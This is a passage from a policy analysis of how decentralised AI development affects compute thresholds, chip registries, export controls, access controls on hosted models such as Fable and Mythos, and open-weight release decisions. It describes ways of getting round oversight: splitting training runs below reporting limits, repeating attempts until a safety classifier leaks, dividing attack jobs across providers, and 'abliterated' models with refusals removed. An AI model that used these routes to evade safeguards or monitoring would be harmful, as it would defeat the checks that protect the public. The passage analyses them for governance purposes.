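The hardware needed for a training run ranges from three servers at the bottom of the table to one of the largest sites in the world at the top.

### Four routes, four properties

The next table applies the four properties to each route.

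| Route | Detectable? | Excludable? | Quantifiable? | Does concentrated supply help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Yes, while runs recruit in public | Partly, since owners of chips can join freely | Yes, if someone keeps a total | Yes for data-centre chips, little for home computers |
| Open release | Only the original run | Not after publication | Only the original run | Yes, for running models on a large scale |
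| Joined parts | The base model's run, but hardly the additions | Hardly, since additions need few chips | Only if the makers share records | Mainly through the base model |
| Groups of models | There is no new run | Through the companies that host models | Training compute does not change | Yes, for running models on a large scale |

Multi-site training by a single company changes little for compute governance. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre compute to train a frontier model, even across several sites. A government can track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. The construction work for fast cables between sites is also hard to hide. Reinforcement learning needs much less communication, which could weaken the argument about cables.

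Pooled training is a bigger problem in principle, because no single participant may be large enough to attract attention. Covenant-72B was trained over the public internet with its chips busy most of the time, so Gretzinger is too quick to dismiss the problem by arguing that such a run "effectively does not run at all". Pooled runs have been easy to find so far, because organisers who want strangers to join have to advertise. It is harder to know whom to give orders to. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network without a central coordinator could train or run a model with no obvious point at which a government could step in. Nobody had built such a network when they wrote, and Covenant-72B still depended on one company's storage service.

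Once a model is openly released, a government can no longer control it by controlling its training. The government can still influence large-scale use, because serving millions of people takes tens of thousands of chips. Kryś and colleagues see those chips as a remaining point of intervention. Intervening there would not help against a small group that needs only a few servers.

Model parts that are trained separately and then joined are the hardest to detect. A data owner in the FlexOlmo experiment needed only about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train its part, one five-thousandth of the EU's threshold for the most capable models. Monitoring every job of that size would cover a large part of ordinary research computing. A regulator would do better to monitor the run that produced the shared base model, if that run took place in its jurisdiction.

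### The thresholds in force

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Above this, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its provider has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if its abilities justify this. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Covenant-72B, trained with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, lies between the two figures. No pooled run with published figures has come near 10^25 FLOP.

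California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. According to the National Law Review, all developers of such models must publish a transparency report and report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in the most urgent cases. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state an assessment of the risks from using their own models. A pooled network could pass 10^26 operations without involving a company of that size, and would then be exempt from these additional requirements.

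New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). There is no federal threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report large training runs, and cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The UK relies on voluntary testing.

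Ansari notes that the EU and American rules depended on figures that developers reported themselves, and that no government had an independent technical means of checking them. California's lawmakers considered requiring independent audits from 2030 but dropped them to address opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The state may now reverse course. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents recommendations from November for mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment, and for a power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. These proposals are not law, and a shutdown order would work only if its recipient controlled every copy of the model.

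### Should the number go up or down?

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises the statement. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss capable models. McCandlish said the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules.

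This casts doubt on the estimate that the largest runs of 2026 used about 10^27 FLOP, which assumes that the earlier trend continued. But "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, may well have used more. If 10^26 FLOP is enough for a model near the frontier, however, such a model used only about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, rather than 2,000 times. A developer could train such a model in 100 days on about one in 700 of the world's AI chips.

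Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that this figure would impose costs on smaller developers and favour well-funded ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and so has more models that only the lower threshold would cover. Sacks's point about cost still stands, because small companies have fewer customers to spread compliance costs across. Lawmakers could exempt developers with low revenue, as California does for its heavier duties, but some of those developers may release strong models for free.

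In Europe, there has also been pressure to raise the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's to 10^26 and review it periodically, because training runs keep growing and a fixed number covers more and more models. Both sides have a point, since growing budgets push ordinary models over a fixed threshold while better methods allow models below it to have dangerous capabilities.

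Kimi K2.5 may already be a case of the second problem. If training the original GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimated ratio between the two models implies that Kimi K2.5 took between 5 and 6 × 10^24. That is below even the EU's threshold, yet the model performed nearly as well as GPT-5. The estimate is uncertain, but a figure 50 per cent higher would still be below the threshold.

A threshold can still be useful as a first filter because it takes little effort to apply. A government can use it to decide which developers to question before anyone has tested the model, and a developer can predict before training whether the threshold will apply. It is much less suitable as the only test. McCandlish wants regulators to also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. The California law leaves some room for revision, since the California Department of Technology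 has to send the legislature recommendations.

### What training compute leaves out

In OpenRouter's test of research tasks, merging two runs of Claude Opus 4.8 raised its score by 6.7 points without any additional training compute.

The extra computing took place when OpenRouter ran the model, and it was tiny in comparison with a training run. Opus 4.8's size is not public, but suppose that it uses 100 billion weights for each token and that the second run and the merging took a million tokens. At two operations per weight, this adds

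2 × 10^11 × 10^6 = 2 × 10^17 FLOP

A user could repeat this 50 million times before the total reached 10^25, so it would not stand out even under a law that counted the computing for each answer. The same applies to panels of different models, with the added difficulty that each model has its own training compute figure. Adding up these figures would not help much, because three weak models could together exceed a threshold that a stronger single model stays under.

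Training compute can also be a poor measure of a single model's ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* considers o1-high, a version of an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Teaching the model to reason probably took less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, but improved the model far more per operation than further pretraining would have. If a law added the two kinds of training together, the total would rise by less than a tenth and would not reflect most of the change in ability.

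Ansari lists further gaps that Pistillo and Villalobos identified. Someone can fine-tune an existing model, transfer abilities from a larger model by distillation, or enlarge a model after its first training run. Each can add capability that the new developer's own compute figure does not reflect. Lawmakers can close some of these gaps by also counting earlier training, as California does when a developer continues to train a model. How far this counting should extend to people who modify someone else's model is a question of legal responsibility.

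### Splitting a run to stay below the limit

Compute structuring means dividing a training run so that no single part reaches a reporting limit. The term comes from banking, where customers sometimes split a large cash deposit into smaller ones to avoid a report to the authorities. Low-communication training makes compute structuring more practical because the parts of a run no longer need to exchange data constantly.

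The EU's and California's thresholds apply to all the compute that went into a model, wherever the chips were, so splitting a run does not change its legal status. A developer who reports honestly has to count the total, but a cloud company or regulator may see only one part and have no reason to look for the others. US banking law makes it an offence to split transactions to avoid reporting, even if the money is legitimate, and AI law could do the same for training runs.

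Kryś and colleagues say that structuring has become much more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. Well-known companies have little to gain, since they have thousands of employees who could report them and customers who want to know where their models come from. A government that wanted to train a model in secret might use its own data centres instead of outside cloud companies. The most likely users are therefore organisations with plenty of money but without trusted access to chips, which is a fairly small group.

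*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends that governments respond to such evasion with whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and thresholds for the memory and compute of clusters.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

"Know your customer" rules like those for banks would require cloud companies to verify the identity, owners and stated purpose of anyone who wanted a large amount of compute. Ansari judges this feasible in the near term. The 2023 executive order already called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

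Cloud companies have much of the necessary information because they record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with what connections, in order to bill them. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which the company adds up each customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at certain fractions of a legal threshold. The company would not need to look at the customer's code or data. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 5.6 million H100-hours.

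Software can also help to recognise training jobs from signs such as power use and network traffic, and in one set of experiments it identified AI training correctly 95 per cent of the time. But when training is rare, most of the jobs it flags may be something else. If 100 of a general cloud company's 10,000 large jobs are AI training, a program that is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job will find 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 others by mistake. Nobody has systematically tested such programs against customers who try to mislead them, and they become less accurate when a run is spread across several companies.

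Customer checks remain useful in a dispersed field if participants rent their chips. They would have applied to Orion-100B, for example. They do not cover people who use their own machines, or customers who move to a country without such rules. Cloud companies would also have to share information to see a customer's total compute use, which raises confidentiality and competition problems. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that work on customer checks was too slow to keep up with the risk of structuring.

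### Chip registries and location checks

A registry would give every advanced chip an identity and track its ownership from manufacture to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term because few factories make the chips. A registry suits dispersed development because it covers chips in small data centres as well as large ones, and it does not depend on how quickly the chips can communicate.

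However, the registry would have to be nearly complete. If it missed 1 per cent of the world's roughly 16 million H100-equivalents, the missing 160,000 could carry out nearly seven simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Chips that owners bought before registration began would be the hardest to include.

Home computers leave a smaller gap in compute governance than one would expect from how many there are. All the hardware used to train Pluralis-8B was equivalent to only about 41 H100s. Governments can leave home graphics cards out of a registry for now without missing any training run near the frontier, and they would not have to register millions of private owners.

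Owners can move a chip after they register it, so exporters also want to know where it is. The main proposal uses the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures the time until the reply arrives. For a delay of t seconds, the distance is at most

300,000 km per second × t / 2

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server it is answering. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so the true distance is usually much shorter. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari summarises, estimate that several dozen servers would suffice and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could support the method.

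Location checks can reveal a smuggled chip, but not what a chip is doing. A foreign customer can rent a chip without moving it, and a pooled run can use chips that are all where their owners declared them. To measure its work, a chip would need a tamper-resistant counter. Ansari reports that nobody has built a working prototype for this purpose. By one estimate, development would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. Even if work had begun in April 2026, the counters would not be widespread before late 2031.

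Inspectors could visit data centres in the meantime, which needs no new technology. But inspections take a lot of labour, and dispersal increases the number of sites. Inspections would work better for checking what a registry or developer reports than for finding unknown training runs.

### Export controls

Export controls are the only one of these measures that governments already enforce on a large scale. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, including ASML's most advanced machines. Ansari cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's assessment that the controls have been "mostly successful" in limiting the spread of the best chips, despite smuggling through third countries.

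Export controls have not stopped Chinese developers from publishing models that are only months behind the frontier. The controls limit how much compute a country has, but developers can partly make up for the shortage with better methods or distillation. Once the weights are public, buyers of permitted chips can also run the models. Export controls are therefore better at slowing a competitor's growth than at keeping a particular capability away from it.

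Decentralised training does not remove this effect. As Kryś and colleagues point out, low-communication methods change how developers can arrange their chips but do not reduce the amount of computing they need. In practice these methods increase it somewhat, so a country that cannot buy enough chips gains little from being able to spread them across sites.

Dispersed training does weaken one type of control, limits on how fast chips can communicate. The American government has asked for comments on a rule that would limit connections from each chip to less than 1 gigabyte per second (8 Gbps) outside an approved group. This would make it hard to assemble a large conventional cluster, but Google's training run across four American regions worked with links of only 2 to 5 Gbps. Kryś and colleagues suggest paying more attention to the equipment that connects chips within a node and to the speed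 of the chips' memory, since each node still needs both, however far it is from the others.

### Does governing compute mean governing all computing?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects to compute governance altogether. AI is software running on general-purpose computers and networks, so in Mueller's view governing compute eventually means governing all computing. Rules that begin with a few giant data centres would spread to smaller ones, then to cloud customers, and finally to what people do on their own machines.

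Kryś and colleagues argue that leading in AI still depends on large amounts of compute, and that the biggest companies can adopt any useful decentralised method themselves. Fast memory alone can account for nearly half the cost of an advanced chip, which keeps many competitors out. Governments can therefore concentrate on the organisations that buy chips by the tens of thousands and leave everyone else alone.

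That answer works well if the aim is to watch the frontier, but less well if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous capability out of circulation. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^23 in about 6.3 years (ln(1,000) / ln(3)). The chips needed for a 100-day run would fall from 23,400 to 23. A government that kept lowering its threshold to follow the capability would end up supervising university departments and small businesses, as Mueller fears.

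The same improvement complicates plans to slow AI development by international agreement. backslashN describes one proposal, Plan A, which would allow researchers to publish better algorithms because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. This works only while dangerous models need large clusters. Anthropic's disclosure brings forward the date at which smaller, unmonitored clusters might be enough, although nobody knows by how much.

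Governments could instead accept that compute controls only delay the spread of new capabilities. They could still use the controls to find out early what the largest developers are building, and use the delay to fix software flaws and prepare other defences. They would not have to supervise every computer, but they would have little control over older capabilities.

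## What would dispersed development do to controls on access?

Compute governance acts on a model before anyone can use it. After training, a company that keeps the model's weights on its own servers can also control who uses the model and for what. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic came to rely on such access controls to keep attackers from using their models' hacking abilities. These controls hold attackers back only until an equally good substitute is available elsewhere, so their value depends on how quickly others can build or assemble one.

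### What a host can do

A company that hosts its model can verify its customers, filter their requests, monitor use, suspend accounts and release the model in stages.

Filters are the main day-to-day control on access. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's filters, called classifiers, as smaller AI systems that follow a conversation and stop the main model from answering when something looks harmful. Harmful security requests are hard to tell from innocent ones, because someone repairing a program and someone attacking it both need to find its flaws. Anthropic therefore has the classifiers block many requests that are probably innocent. As a result, a person who gets slightly past the filter usually receives only harmless help, but honest programmers get more refusals.

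Even a good filter leaks if people can keep trying. If it stops a particular trick 99 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99^n

If each attempt to get past a model's safeguards independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 5 per cent for five attempts and 63 per cent for a hundred. The provider has to notice repeated attempts and close the account, and it has to know who the customer is so that they can't open another. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate such attempts, despite what its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls "real costs for us with customers".

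### Defenders first

Anthropic used a very restrictive staged release for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put the model on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners that received access instead, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. Both groups were to repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

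Anthropic's first *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The model was now finding flaws faster than people could verify, report and repair them. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations, as its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June.

A week later it began to sell one model in two forms. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its classifiers redirected risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was available only to approved partners. The split has lasted, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams and life scientists to apply for the less restricted version through separate verification programmes.

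OpenAI has a comparable scheme with three levels. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published software flaw. The standard GPT-5.5 refuses to write code that exploits the flaw. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the code so that the defender can test a repair. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gives to a smaller group after stronger checks, will try the code on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber differs from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing less, and OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable.

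OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to organisations in its Daybreak programme for defenders. Paying customers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

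These schemes give two companies considerable power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm that is turned down has to compete with rivals that have a better model.

### The export-control directive of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the licence requirement the first use of export controls to restrict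 access to an AI model.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposed the controls, and Anthropic turned off both models |
| 26 June | The department allowed listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls on both models |
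| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide |

The letter of 26 June let Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick change the list of approved organisations "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Lutnick also confirmed the final easing of the controls (Fortune, 2026). Even then, Anthropic kept coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners would regain access to Mythos 5.

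The first letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department can use to tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Such a notice takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions the letter cited. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, although the letter applied to foreign nationals of every country. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

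It is doubtful that these provisions cover the use of a hosted model. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if somebody "releases" the technology. A Fable customer sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

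It could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation. The Harvard essay answers that engineers can likewise sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version inside the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein thinks the government plausibly has authority over the weights and perhaps over particular dangerous answers, but is much less sure that this authority extends to all remote use. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

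The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that made a "cyber weapon" usable. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the single piece of attack code in Amazon's report.

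Anthropic is an interested party, but its account is much more specific than the government's. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it. Four members of Congress (2026) had already asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. If Anthropic's tests are right, those models did have the capability, and the order could not have kept it from anyone.

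### How far a panel replaced Fable

Within about a day of the shutdown, OpenRouter was advertising its panel product, Fusion, as a substitute for Fable 5. Fusion was a reasonable substitute for research questions, judging by OpenRouter's own test, but Fable 5 was stronger at long-running tasks and software repair.

A company could not always switch models immediately either. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check customer commitments and data rules before moving work to another model.

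Fusion was no replacement for Mythos 5. OpenRouter had not tested it on hacking, and its panels used models that refuse many hacking requests from ordinary customers. The panels also relied on Opus 4.8 to write the final answers, which was possible only because the order did not cover Opus 4.8. The public could therefore partly replace the model it lost, but approved defenders probably had no equivalent to Mythos 5.

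### How long a head start lasts

An access control delays a capability until the first good substitute arrives, whichever route it takes:

head start = the smallest of (t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄)

Each t is the time until a substitute appears by one of four routes: open release, a group of models, joined parts or pooled training. Delaying three of these routes doesn't help if the fourth produces a substitute early.

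At present, controls on access to a capability usually work only until someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5, and UK AISI found the two about equally good at attacking three simulated networks. The controls on Mythos 5 therefore gave defenders roughly five more months to prepare for this kind of attack. They may have given defenders longer for other kinds, because Moonshot had weakened its model's ability to write working exploits.

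Groups of models can be available sooner because they need no new training. Each provider's filters can check only what that provider sees, so an attacker could divide a job into innocent-looking parts and send each to a different company. A group made only of open-weight models avoids the hosted models' filters altogether, but its members are weaker.

Adding separately trained parts to a model could shorten the wait after each open release. FlexOlmo's added parts took little compute to train, so a group with good private data on software attacks might quickly make a new open model better at hacking. But the FlexOlmo experiments covered subjects such as mathematics and news, and a part for hacking might be much harder to train. Pooled training does not yet shorten the head start, since its largest run produced a model comparable to those of 2023. If pooled training catches up, a network like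 the one Pluralis plans, in which no participant holds all the weights, could still filter requests, provided its contributors agreed on what to block.

The ability to carry out cyberattacks also spreads among a single company's products. Without safeguards, Anthropic's generally available Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 per cent on a test of cyberattacks, compared with 61.7 per cent for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 per cent. Anthropic now has to guard its generally available models as carefully as it guarded its restricted one, and so does every other developer that reaches this level.

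### Which capabilities are hardest to replace

Attackers can most easily find substitutes for a stronger model when each attempt is easy to check. In July, Kimi K3 completed a long simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, 22 attempts would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²²). An attacker can then use repeated attempts in place of a stronger model, although on a real network each failure may alert the defenders.

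Using many agents together does not help with tasks that the available models cannot do at all. Kimi K3, for example, never gained full control of the Chrome browser in testing, and ten copies of it would probably have done little better. Long attacks in which each step depends on the one before are also hard to divide among agents, since teams of agents did worse than single agents on planning tasks of that kind.

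Biological weapons differ because testing an answer takes laboratory work. A person with a hundred suggestions from a panel of models cannot quickly find out which is right, and models that share errors may agree on a wrong one. A panel should therefore be a poor substitute for a model with real expertise, but these obstacles offer no protection once somebody publishes such a model.

### Controls that would remain

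Companies that route requests to many models could take over some of the checking. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that export controls might apply to any system that passes prompts to a restricted model, including one that switches to it automatically. A routing company sees requests that a customer has divided among several providers, so it might recognise an attack that each provider would miss. It could also verify each customer once and tell every provider which customers it had approved.

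Checks at OpenRouter and similar companies would stop casual misuse and make serious misuse more laborious, but everyone else would lose some privacy. Anyone can get around these checks by running routing software on their own computer and opening separate accounts. Companies that host open-weight models could also apply filters, since few people can run the largest models themselves. But an attacker would need only one host without filters, perhaps in another country.

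Companies use contract terms against distillation or blending to delay substitutes. These terms work best against large, identifiable customers, and they can harm research. Anthropic had a policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing model, and dropped it after researchers complained. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, sees such episodes as steps towards a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide which research may happen. Telling users about a restriction is fairer, but it also helps determined competitors work around it.

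For biology, governments can control the supply of synthetic DNA rather than the model. Companies that make DNA to order can compare requested sequences with those of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. These checks work whether the customer used Mythos, a panel or a textbook. They are incomplete, because some laboratories can make DNA themselves and a buyer can split an order between suppliers. Hacking has no equivalent material to control, since an attacker needs little more than a computer and a connection to the target.

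The remaining option is to repair the software first. In August, Anthropic began to give more defenders the results of Mythos 5 without letting them use the model directly. A customer submits its own code and receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot ask for an attack (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Since repairs have become the bottleneck, money and staff for maintainers may now do more good than another month of restricted access.

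### What the delay costs

Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser, objects to government limits on who may use frontier models. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argues that developers recover much of a model's enormous cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so "every week of delay" shortens that period. He also argues that the data centres now under construction depend on customers around the world, and that nobody would build them to serve a hundred companies chosen by Washington.

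The June order made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, which is about 16 per cent of a model's most profitable period if its lead over open-weight competitors lasts four months. Dispersed development would shorten that lead, so the developer would lose a larger share of it with each week of delay, and the public would get fewer months of protection in return.

Ball's objection is much weaker against the split between Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could sell Fable 5 to the whole world and restrict only the work its classifiers flagged as dangerous. The case for restricting that work is strong, because defenders had thousands of serious flaws to repair and an attacker with the same model could have found them too. Five months is enough time to fix many of them.

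The June order is harder to defend on these grounds because it also cut off the organisations doing the repairs from Mythos 5 for two weeks. A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, makes this criticism and adds that Chinese competitors gained from the confusion.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear standards. So far there is an executive order from June 2026, which lets developers show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners for early access. The scheme is voluntary, although Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools" it can use if they ignore it.

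## What would dispersed development do to release decisions and legal responsibility?

Access controls protect a model only while its developer keeps the weights private. The developer usually decides alone whether to publish them. If it publishes them, the law has to specify who must test the model, report accidents and answer for harm. Deciding whether to publish and assigning responsibility both become harder when many developers have similar models, or when one product contains the work of people who have never met.

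### A decision that nobody can reverse

A company can switch off a hosted model as soon as it discovers a danger, but it cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Open-weight models "cannot be contained" after release, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, because others can fine-tune them to get around their safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of "abliterated" versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, altered to stop them refusing requests, have appeared since its release in August 2025. The European Commission can ask a provider to recall a model from the EU market, but this would remove only the copies the provider controls.

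A company needs to be more certain that a model is safe to publish its weights than to host it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a model will enable crimes causing $100 million of harm a month. If the company hosts the model, notices the crimes and withdraws it after one month, the expected harm is 0.05 × $100 million, or $5 million. If the company publishes the weights, criminals can use them for perhaps 20 months before defenders catch up, so the expected harm is $100 million. The benefits of publishing may still be greater, but a mistake would cause 20 times as much harm.

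A developer can look for such mistakes before release. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, and fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, as an attacker might. This is the right test for an open-weight model, because others may soon remove its refusals after release. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks and Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro for a similar purpose. But each company decided for itself which results were good enough.

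### What a release adds

OpenAI published gpt-oss after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than other existing models. Researchers call this a test of marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes − risk if it does not

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a policy paper from Stanford University, set out a framework for assessing marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds. An assessor names a specific threat, considers existing defences, estimates the added risk, and states how uncertain the estimate is. The paper applied the framework to seven kinds of misuse, including phishing and voice cloning, and found that earlier studies had rarely assessed marginal risk rigorously.

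The reasoning is sound for a single release. If someone else will publish an equally capable model in four months, publishing now adds only four months of harm, or $20 million instead of the $100 million in the example above. If such a model is already available, publishing another adds little or no harm, and withholding it mainly deprives honest users.

This reasoning causes problems when several developers use it. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models and each expects the other to publish in a month. Each calculates that its own release adds $5 million of expected harm, so both publish, and the total expected harm is $100 million. Both calculated correctly, but neither had a reason to wait under the test. With more developers near the frontier, it becomes more likely that one will publish soon, so the least cautious developer sets the standard for the rest.

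That standard can be low. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on tests of GLM-5.2 by the non-profit SaferAI. The model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and refused none of the risky ones. A developer that compares its model with GLM-5.2 will easily meet the standard.

Small increases in risk also add up. If an attack has a 1.0 per cent chance of succeeding each year without AI, and each generation of open models adds 0.2 percentage points, the chance is 3.0 per cent after ten generations. A developer that accepts any increase of up to 0.3 points over the current level would approve all ten. If it measured the increase against the world without AI, it would reject the second generation, which brings the total increase to 0.4 points.

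*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these two starting points post-AI and pre-AI baselines, and finds that developers do not consistently state which one they use. Neither is enough alone, because under a pre-AI baseline a developer would withhold a model even when an identical one is free to download, while a post-AI baseline does not show the overall rise in risk. Developers could easily report both.

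California in effect compares dangerous information from a frontier model with what the public could find without AI. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), such information does not count towards catastrophic risk if the public can find it in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's output by showing that a competitor's model provides the same information.

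### What companies' safety frameworks allow

Many developers publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they will apply. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025. At least six allowed for comparisons with competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

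| Developer | Role of competitors' models, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It may lower its protections if a competitor reaches a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It may do so if overall risk does not rise meaningfully, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the competitor |
| Google DeepMind | It may reduce security if public models with weaker security are about as capable |
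| Meta | It considers a model critical only if that particular model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Meta's rule has a gap. If two models could each enable the same attack, neither counts as critical because neither is unique. The exception in Anthropic's rule applied only in an "extreme emergency" in 2023, but a year later it had grown to cover any competitor without equivalent protections.

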